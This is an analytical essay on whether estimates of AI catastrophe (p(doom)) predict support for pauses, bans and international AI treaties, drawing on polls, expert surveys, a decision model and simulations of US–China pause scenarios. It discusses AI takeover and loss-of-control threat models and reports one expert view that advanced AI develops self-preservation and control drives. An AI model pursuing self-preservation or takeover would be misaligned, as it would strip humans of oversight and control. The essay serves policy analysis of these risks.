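On its own, trust in government was almost uncorrelated with support for slowing or banning AI. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people with those kinds of trust tend to want fewer restrictions. Once Bullock and colleagues adjusted for this, trust in government did predict more support for both policies, though only about a third as strongly as perceived risk for slowing AI and a fifth as strongly for banning it. Two of the three questions behind the measure were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it probably partly captures a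 belief that regulation would work. A person who thinks governments are powerless has less reason to ask for a ban, even if they are very frightened of AI.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the large gap between their correlations of 0.64 and 0.11. Lundgren and Tallberg used a single risk question, covered seven countries, and asked whether AI "requires regulation", which an AI enthusiast can easily accept. Bullock and colleagues combined four questions, surveyed one country, and asked about measures that an enthusiast would strongly oppose. In both studies, worried people wanted more caution, whether that meant choosing safety over innovation or supporting a ban. There is much less evidence that worry predicts who they think should impose that caution.

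### Experts and officials

Experts show a similar pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who see AI as a controllable tool believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent believe that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

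People in the first cluster tended to want AGI sooner than other respondents did. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents also rated the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Among these respondents, beliefs about whether people can control AI were related to both how dangerous they thought AI was and how soon they wanted AGI.

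General expressions of concern were less informative. Some 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

Field's sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the people he contacted responded, and the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, came mostly from the fellowship programme where he did the work. He also asked only about the timing of AGI, so two experts who both answered "eventually, but not soon" could still disagree about whether to reach AGI through a treaty or through a slow national project.

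Among politicians, party can predict support for AI regulation better than expectations about AI's effects do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI, yet in 2023 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans thought the government should regulate it. Perceived danger still seems to have mattered. Between the two surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, the share of officials expecting AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Worry and support can rise together over time even when party explains more of the disagreement at any one time. The policies in this survey were almost all domestic, such as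 data privacy and retraining for workers.

### What polls say about danger and regulation

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 73% of Americans polled in September 2026 were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Answers to a poll question about "risk" may therefore mostly reflect worries about fraud, weapons or surveillance.

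Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options a survey offers. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that more than two-thirds of voters supported legislation that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in October opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

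The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) helps explain how such results can coexist. In June 2026, the institute, an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Voters could have given both answers without changing their estimate of the danger. Many apparently wanted some protection and chose the ban when it was the only protection available.

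The same poll allows a rough test of whether people concerned about AI also support international cooperation. In it, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, but only 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards, and 26% opposed it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of voters took the danger seriously without supporting coordination, including at least 10% who opposed it. Coordinating with allies is also a much milder proposal than a treaty that includes China.

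Worry also poorly predicts whom voters want to monitor AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together in December 2025. Voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. Women and younger voters were more likely than men and older voters to want slower development, but they leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself. Men and voters over 65 were keener on moving fast and preferred Congress. The pollsters did not offer an international body as an option.

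Many people support international governance of AI when a survey offers it as an option. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations were among the most popular answers, along with national regulators and independent scientists, while technology companies came fourth.

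This survey also has some evidence that worry about AI and internationalism can go together. The pollsters sorted people by how much they knew about what AI can already do. In the most knowledgeable group, 79% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and international scientific organizations were the top choice for who should decide. In the least knowledgeable group, 48% said so, and companies were the top choice. But the more knowledgeable people were also older, richer and better educated, any of which might explain their preference for international scientific organizations. Many people may also think of such an organization as a source of good advice rather than an inspectorate with the power to close a data centre.

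### What changes when a question mentions China

Rivalry with China is the most common argument in American politics against restraining AI, so pollsters often include it in their questions. The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich. In its poll, which dates from mid-2024 or earlier, 66% of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%.

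A shift of about 15 points within one interview is large, though half of respondents still wanted limits after the prompt. The prompt concerned China, not the chance that AI itself causes a disaster, so it probably shifted answers by changing what people saw as the downsides of restraint. The sponsor had an interest in finding such a shift, and respondents may have guessed the purpose of the second question.

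In the same poll, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. This distrust is a serious obstacle to campaigning for a treaty that relies on promises. It is a weaker guide to support for a treaty with inspections, which someone might support precisely because they don't trust the other side. The pollsters asked about trust in general and didn't describe any verification.

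More recent polls suggest that voters usually still favour caution when asked to weigh it against competition with China. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a pollster that mostly works for Democrats and progressive causes. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing America's lead. In another Change Research survey a year earlier, however, a majority had also wanted to keep that lead and slow China's progress.

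Voters can want both things because most survey questions don't make them choose. When RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China. RAND concluded that worry about a Chinese lead comes from people's general view of China and not from fears about AI in particular. If that is right, the worry that draws people towards a race has little to do with how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

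Republicans and Democrats also disagree more about the AI race than about the danger of AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, a gap of 20 points. The gap was only five points on the AI Policy Institute's question about losing control of AI, asked the same month. Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, so many people would see "staying ahead" as an effort to catch up.

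By autumn 2026, the American public gave keeping AI under human control a much higher priority than competing with China. In one poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while slightly less than half thought competing with China was highly important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These answers don't show what people would choose if keeping control required an agreement with China.

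### The missing study

None of these surveys measured p(doom) and support for specific international policies in the same people. The academic studies that connected risk with policy used broad measures of risk. A respondent who expects AI to destroy millions of jobs and one who expects it to kill everyone could both call AI "always a risk". Bullock and colleagues asked about extinction, but averaged the answers with those to three milder questions. Bryson Gillette asked how likely, from 0 to 100, "significant harm" would be if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. The answers are therefore estimates of a conditional risk, and "significant harm" is vague.

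A better study would put four sets of questions to each respondent:

- The probability of a precisely described catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, by a stated year and on the current course.
- The probability of the same catastrophe given each of several policies, including a verified treaty, a national AGI project and a race to a decisive lead.
- A series of forced choices between those policies, with features such as inspections and Chinese participation varied at random, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.
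- The other beliefs that might decide the matter, such as how long it would take to make advanced AI safe, whether rivals would cheat, and which outcomes would be worst.

The respondents should include members of the public, AI researchers and officials in both China and the United States, and many should be people who aren't worried. A sample of about 800 gives a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1, and several of the surveys above were larger, so sample size is not the main obstacle.

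The analysis would have to look for opposite effects in different people. Let *T* be someone's support for a treaty on a ten-point scale, *R* their estimate of the risk on the current course, and *V* the probability they give to rivals complying, both from 0 to 1. A simple statistical model is

$$T = a + bR + cV + dRV$$

In this model, raising *R* changes support for the treaty at the rate *b* + *dV*, which depends on how much the person trusts rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is −2 and *d* is 8. For someone who is sure rivals would cheat (*V* = 0), the rate is −2, so a higher risk estimate means less support for the treaty. For someone who gives compliance a 75% chance, the rate is +4, and at 25% it is zero. If trust averaged 25% and was unrelated to people's risk estimates, a pollster who measured only *R* and *T* would find no overall link, even though risk strongly affected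 many respondents' support.

If the results showed that p(doom) predicted the choice between a treaty and a race about as well as Bullock and colleagues' risk scale predicted support for bans, and the other beliefs added little, then people's estimates of catastrophe would be a good guide to their views on international governance after all. If p(doom) predicted only how much restraint people wanted, while trust in rivals predicted whether they wanted a treaty, the pattern in existing surveys would hold for catastrophic risk too. Testing the causal claim would still require a separate experiment.

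## Why does a probability of catastrophe not select a policy?

Which policy to choose depends on how much each one would change the risk of catastrophe, and p(doom) measures only the size of that risk. A patient who knows that a disease has a 30% chance of killing them can't decide whether to have surgery until they also know how often the operation works and how often it makes things worse. Two patients with the same disease can sensibly choose differently if one has a much better surgeon.

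### A model of the choice

Suppose governments are deciding whether to try a treaty that halts or caps AI development. Four probabilities matter:

- *r* is the risk on the current course.
- *h* is the risk if the treaty holds.
- *c* is the risk if governments try the treaty and it collapses.
- *s* is the chance that it holds.

Even supporters of a treaty put *s* below 100%. Scher and colleagues admit that secret data centres could undermine their agreement, as could new methods that get much more out of running or adjusting existing models.

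The total risk of trying the treaty is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

$$sh + (1-s)c$$

Trying it is safer than staying on the current course when this total is less than *r*. If success would lower the risk and failure would raise it, that happens when

$$s > \frac{c-r}{c-h}$$

The top of the fraction is the risk that a failed attempt would add. The bottom is that added risk plus the risk that a successful attempt would remove. So if failure would add much less risk than success would remove, a small chance of success is enough.

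Suppose two people both put the risk on the current course at 30%. They agree that a treaty would lower the risk to 10% if it held and raise it to 35% if it collapsed. Trying the treaty therefore reduces the risk only if its chance of holding is above 5/25, or 20%. One person puts that chance at 60%, which makes the risk of trying 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%, and so backs the treaty. The other puts it at 10%, which makes the risk of trying 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 35% = 32.5%, worse than doing nothing. Neither has made a mistake, and they have the same p(doom) if that means the risk on the current course, so an estimate of that risk does not logically imply a policy.

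A disagreement about *c* can have the same effect. Two people might both give the treaty a 40% chance of holding, but the first might think a collapse would raise the risk to 35% and the second might think 50%. The second person would then need the treaty to have more than a 50% chance of holding, so only the first would support it.

Someone who opposes the treaty may not want the current course either. Suppose the first two people also agree that a national AGI project would carry a 25% risk. The first still prefers the treaty, because they put its risk at 20%. The second now prefers the national project, because they think it is less risky than both the current course and the treaty.

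The model also shows how a higher estimate of the risk can push people in opposite directions. In the example, success cuts the risk to a third of *r* and failure raises it by a sixth. If those proportions stayed the same for every *r*, the reduction in risk from trying the treaty would be

$$r\left[\tfrac{2}{3}s - \tfrac{1}{6}(1-s)\right]$$

The bracket is positive whenever *s* is above 20%, whatever *r* is. Doubling *r* from 30% to 60% doubles the first person's gain from 10 points to 20 and the second person's loss from 2.5 points to 5, so each has a stronger reason for the view they already held.

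### How much the policy can change the risk

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates two countries developing AI, one six months ahead of the other. The main risk figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrative, so the differences between policies are more informative than the figures.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
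| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Only the leader obeys a monthly limit on risk | 97% |

Safety research continues during all the pauses in the table.

The last row is surprising because a monthly limit on how much risk a country may run does make the leader's own AI safer. Without a rival, it would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But the leader slows down most towards the end, when its systems are already very capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, and both countries then have dangerous systems at once. On these assumptions, someone who was alarmed by the 80% and campaigned for strict domestic regulation would make a catastrophe more likely.

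The table also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the second country continues anyway, Gan finds that the risk is 99% with a race and 79% with the 24-month pause. People who held either assumption would sound extremely pessimistic about a race. But those who held the table's assumption would expect the pause to reduce the risk by 73 percentage points, while those who thought the second country would continue would expect a reduction of only 20.

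### Would a failed treaty be worse than none?

The argument for a high *c* is that a pause gives more companies and countries time to acquire the chips and software needed for rapid recursive self-improvement, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. If the deal then broke down, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed. The build-up would also make a breakdown more likely, because a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who suspected a rival of planning one would be tempted to go first.

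The deal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026. The United States and China would slow development, share research and audit each other's data centres to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. To address the dry-tinder problem, the plan relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could wreck the other's computing capacity if the deal failed. If that worked, it would lower *c*, and the threat might also help the deal hold.

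A failed treaty could also leave the world safer than no treaty. In Gan's simulation, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. After the 12-month mutual pause, both countries start racing again with more computing power than before, yet the total risk is 27% instead of 80%. A treaty that collapsed openly after a year would have much the same effect. If *c* is lower than *r*, governments should try even a treaty they are certain will fail, provided it lasts long enough for the research to help.

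However, this result follows partly from the simulation's assumptions. Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how much more capable it is and how much safety research has been done, but not directly on how fast developers got there. In Forethought's argument, speed itself is dangerous. A secret breakout could also be worse than an open collapse, because one side would keep waiting while the other advanced. I don't see how anyone could settle *c* without first deciding how much speed matters.

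Even people who are all very worried disagree in this way. *AI 2040* also considered Plan S, a complete shutdown. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is sympathetic to Plan S but argues that it would be hard to get governments to agree, that the agreement would be unstable, and that a breakdown could be quite bad. On this view, a shutdown has a low *s* and a high *c* in the model.

Nate Soares prefers the shutdown. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He expects people working on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He therefore thinks Plan A would be very dangerous even if both governments kept every promise, so his *h* is high. He still thinks it might be worth attempting, because it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

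### When the size of the risk matters

A treaty cannot remove more risk than exists, so it can achieve at most *r* − *h*. A low estimate of the risk therefore limits how much a treaty could be worth.

Another person might put the risk at 5% on the current course, 1% under a working treaty, and 5.5% after a collapse, and give the treaty a 60% chance of holding. Trying it lowers the risk to 2.8%, a gain of 2.2 points. The threshold is only about 11%, compared with 20% in the first example, so if catastrophe were the only concern, this person should back the treaty too.

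But a treaty has drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or more surveillance. Suppose this person and the treaty's supporter in the first example both consider those drawbacks as bad as a 5-percentage-point increase in catastrophic risk.

| | Risk on the current course | Risk if governments try the treaty | Reduction | Reduction minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 5 points |
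| Lower estimate | 5% | 2.8% | 2.2 points | −2.8 points |

The cost reverses only the second person's choice. Better inspections wouldn't restore that person's support, because even a treaty that was certain to hold would remove only 4 points of risk. The first person still supports the treaty, but the cost raises the minimum chance of holding that this person requires from 20% to 40%. Someone with the same 30% estimate who gave the treaty a one-in-three chance of holding would now oppose it.

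Gan also ran the simulation with the risk from the race set at 28% instead of 80%, and found that cooperation was worth less to both governments.

This may partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans so well in the survey by Bullock and colleagues. A general sample includes many people who think the danger is small, and for them almost any serious drawback outweighs the benefit. Among people who all put the risk above 10%, the benefit more often outweighs the drawbacks, so their opinions of the treaty itself should explain more of their disagreement.

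Very high estimates matter for a different reason, which is that they leave little room for a failed treaty to raise the risk. Forethought makes this point about its own objection, noting that if rapid self-improvement by AI is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. Suppose a working treaty would cut the risk from 99% to 50%. Even if its collapse made extinction certain, the treaty would be worth trying if it had more than a 2% chance of holding.

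Near certainty of catastrophe comes close to ruling out the current course, but leaves open what should replace it. A person who is 99% sure of catastrophe still has to compare a treaty with alternatives such as sabotaging other countries' AI projects, and a short pause with a long one. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might be much safer than continuing the AI race but still too short.

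### The policy forecast inside p(doom)

So far, p(doom) has meant the risk on the current course. Some people instead average over what governments might do. Let *q* be the chance that governments adopt a treaty that works. Ignoring other policies, the overall figure is

$$p = qh + (1-q)r$$

Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 50% on the current course and 10% under a working treaty. One thinks governments are 80% likely to adopt such a treaty, which gives a p(doom) of 18%. The other thinks they are 10% likely to, which gives a p(doom) of 46%. They disagree only about what governments will do, and both think a treaty would cut the risk by 40 percentage points. A third person, who thinks the risk is 18% with or without a treaty, has the same p(doom) as the first but no reason to want a treaty.

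A high p(doom) can therefore reflect despair about governments rather than doubt that a treaty would work. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives an example. The writer's figure is about 80%, though the writer warns that it is poorly calibrated. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that the American government stops everyone on the planet from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, and the rest is the chance that the writer is completely wrong. If the American government announced such a policy tomorrow and seemed able to enforce it, the 80% would presumably fall a long way, although nothing about AI itself would have changed.

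*AI 2040* also recommends a policy, Plan A, that its forecasters don't expect. The Japanese website Timewell reports that they give Plan A a 3–15% chance and consider a full-speed race the most likely path, at 25–50%. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". If its forecasters gave an overall p(doom), most of it would probably come from policies they advise against.

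An overall figure is also circular when the people who read it are the ones choosing the policy. Suppose a group of experts reports a risk of 18% because they expect a treaty. A minister decides that 18% is too low to justify a treaty and drops the idea, which raises the risk to 50%. The experts' figure was reasonable only as long as the minister didn't use it to reject the treaty. Private citizens can mostly ignore this problem because one person rarely changes the odds of a treaty by much, but the American and Chinese governments largely determine *q* themselves.

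This can distort surveys too. If supporters of a treaty are also more hopeful that governments will adopt one, they will give a lower p(doom) than people who see the same risk on the current course but have given up on governments. Support for a treaty would then correlate less with p(doom) than with estimates of the risk on the current course.

### Asking for a policy instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants estimates that depend on what people do, but he also doubts the numbers themselves. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argued that forcing rough intuitions into numbers can damage a person's thinking, and that few people have the training to state such numbers meaningfully. He thinks people use p(doom) to identify themselves, like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

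One commenter who answered his alternative question, about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, believes that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence and that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence, even in principle. If AGI needs far more computing power than today's leading models, the commenter's minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt, which the United States and China would enforce through a military treaty. If a training run costing under $50 million would be enough, perhaps no policy would work. The commenter has the same fear in both cases, but the answer depends on how easy it would be to build AGI in secret. Another commenter recalled arguing with someone about the value of free speech and getting nowhere until they discussed specific rules for social media, on which they quickly agreed.

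One objection was that policies only change the odds of extinction. A critic asked whether a policy that left a 50%, 10% or 1% chance of extinction would count. A defender compared this to asking how to fix a door. If someone says the hinge needs replacing, nobody demands the probability that a new hinge will work. The reply was that doors are far easier than the future. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for the next 50 years, though they could have discussed which policies would best support peace, and how.

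Another critic worried that asking for a single policy draws attention to dramatic measures, when several modest ones might be enough together. As someone pointed out, this is easy to fix by counting a package of measures as one policy. The same critic's harder objection is that the policy a person names follows from their beliefs about how AI will develop, just as p(doom) does, so it may not reveal much about those beliefs either.

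Some people in the discussion preferred to keep probabilities but make them more specific. The person who reposted the thread suggested separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the overall risk. The narrower estimate doesn't include a forecast about governments. But one commenter objected that techniques will have changed by the time developers can build superintelligence, so the figure could greatly exaggerate the danger. An estimate of the risk on the current course has to include the safety research that people will do anyway. Another commenter already thinks about the chance of a bad outcome given particular facts about misalignment and a particular plan for dealing with it, which is very close to estimating *r*, *h* and *c* separately.

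I think Yudkowsky's question is better than asking for p(doom) on governance, because it at least gets people to name a policy. But it covers only what would work if governments did it, so it leaves out *s* and *c*. The two people in the first example could both answer that the minimum policy is a worldwide halt, yet one would vote to attempt it and the other, who gives it a 10% chance of holding, would vote against it.

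## Does the choice depend on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe?

At the end of November 2026, Amodei and Lifland disagreed publicly about whether to pause AI. Both take AI catastrophe seriously and want AI to advance more slowly, but much of their disagreement is about how long safety work will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that nobody can reduce AI's risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He was referring to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The next day, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

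Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So by his own account, losing the third belief alone would reverse his policy.

Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI systems speed up the research. His colleague Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

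### The time needed and the time available

Suppose the United States is ahead in AI but needs extra time, compared with going at full speed, to make advanced AI safe. If it can take that time without its closest rival catching up, a domestic slowdown is enough. If it can't, it needs its rivals to slow down too, through an agreement or a halt that binds everyone, unless it can hold them back by force.

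Two people could both put the risk of catastrophe from a full-speed race at 50% and agree that the lead is six months. If one thinks making advanced AI safe will take four extra months and the other thinks it will take four extra years, the first should support domestic regulation and the second should support a treaty.

*N* also depends on how much risk a person will accept. In Gan's simulation, a pause by both countries reduced the risk to 7% if it lasted two years and 2.3% if it lasted three. Someone who would accept a 7% risk therefore needs a pause one year shorter than someone who would accept no more than 2.3%, even if they agree about everything else. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives a figure for "very small", so they may partly disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

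Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says a domestic slowdown would be enough, and infers this view from how little Amodei's essay says about international coordination. Amodei does want the United States to pursue safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's view that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That view concerns *L*, but whether the precautions would make superintelligence safe depends on *N*.

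One of Amodei's proposals shows how quickly a slowdown could use up the lead. He wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before developers can use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. This would interrupt recursive self-improvement. Lifland's group modelled the effect on two milestones, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement:

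| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has agreed to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very wide distributions. Lifland thinks both measures are worthwhile but wants a longer waiting period. Delaying a pretraining run (the first stage of training an AI) by six weeks while other research continues would achieve much less. The model gives a delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low.

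### How long is the American lead?

The available measurements compare the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the American lead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, and it grew because no better open-weight model had appeared since. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap is wider on cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3,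 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best models depend heavily on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were then four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions were private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which may make it look closer to the best models than it is.

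A three-month lead might be too short for the longer waiting period. Lifland's estimated delay of 3.5 to 5 months to white-collar automation is longer than Raschka's 93 days but shorter than the six to seven months on cybersecurity. Whether the United States could follow Amodei's proposal without losing its lead depends on which measurement best reflects the abilities that matter. By any of them, it would clearly lose its lead if it alone waited the decade Larsen ​proposes.

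These figures could be wrong because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real American lead is longer if American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, and shorter if the reverse is true. Nationality also doesn't fully explain the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, further than Kimi, even though other American companies had the best models in the world.

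The lead might also last longer than these figures suggest if Chinese developers rely on copying American advances, because an American slowdown would then slow them too. If every month of American delay set China back half a month, a three-month lead would allow a six-month slowdown. A five-year slowdown would require each month of American delay to set China back 95% of a month. Copying might therefore make a modest domestic slowdown possible, but probably not one that lasts for years.

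A lead also helps with safety only if the leader is willing to slow down. The AI Futures Project expects that the winner of the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Theft and Christiano's pause

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, worries that the lead could suddenly disappear. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress, meaning the search for better ways to train AI, until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. If a company built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would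 leak or be stolen. The company could then see its models going wrong and still be unable to slow down.

So a company might believe it has a six-month lead when it has none. Securing its secrets would use up some of the lead, but the company could rely on the rest. Suppose the lead is seven months, better security takes two, and safety work takes another four. The company can do both and have a month left. With a three-month lead, the security work would leave only one month for safety work, so the company would also need its rivals to slow down.

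Christiano's estimates of the risk depend on what developers do. He told Patel that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, but "significantly more" than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Christiano's chance of a disastrous outcome at full speed as 50%, with no time limit. These figures are consistent if the 50% is roughly the chance of disaster once somebody builds superintelligence that way, because a third of 50% is about 17% over the coming year, significantly more than 10%.

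Despite his 50% estimate, Christiano starts with what the AI companies can do themselves rather than with a treaty, because he thinks that without good security they will lose the ability to slow down at all. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants the pause to last until both security and alignment are ready. If alignment takes years, the pause would outlast any of the measured leads, and he would face the same problem as Lifland.

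### Plan A, Plan B and China's answer

The AI Futures Project's advice depends on how China responds. Lifland wants the United States to seek an international deal first, which could be either Plan A or Plan S. If China insists on racing, he falls back on Plan B, in which the United States would sabotage Chinese AI projects to lengthen its lead and spend the extra time on safety.

The same person could campaign for a treaty one year and support something close to a national AGI project a few years later without changing their estimate of the danger, because they had learned something about China's willingness to agree to a treaty. Whether China would agree doesn't follow from how dangerous AI is.

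*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The third column gives the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world.

| Plan | What happens | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and open up AI research | About 6 years | 72% |
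| B | The United States sabotages Chinese projects and spends its longer lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 50% |
| C+ | The United States slows development through domestic regulation and uses measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety, without domestic regulation | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | The companies race at close to full speed | About 1 year | 25% |

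Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. On these figures, a race carries a 75% risk of a takeover whatever China says, while the best alternative carries a risk of 28% or 50%, depending on China's answer (Hamamoto gives no figure for Plan S).

Amodei's legislative proposals look most like Plan C+. Lifland gives that plan a 55% chance of ending in an AI takeover, which is far from "very small". So they probably disagree more about the risk under careful domestic regulation than about the risk of a race.

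However, extra time explains only part of the differences between the plans. Plan C takes only about five weeks (0.1 years) longer than Plan D, yet its chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Plan A takes three or four years longer than Plan B, and its chance is 22 points higher. Much of Plan C's advantage must come from how the leading company uses its time, since developers racing under Plan D might spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. In this respect, Lifland's own figures support Amodei's argument that the risk depends heavily on how people build AI, though they also suggest that good choices are not enough without more time.

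Plan B would be dangerous in other ways. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Hamamoto describes it, the president announces an American-led coalition and merges the leading companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under presidential control. Cyberattacks between the United States and China lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AI systems and moving closer to war. The plan's designers have "complicated feelings" about it. They think even a well-run Plan B would be significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S, and they worry that a government might adopt the sabotage without the slowdown.

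### When even an international agreement is too short

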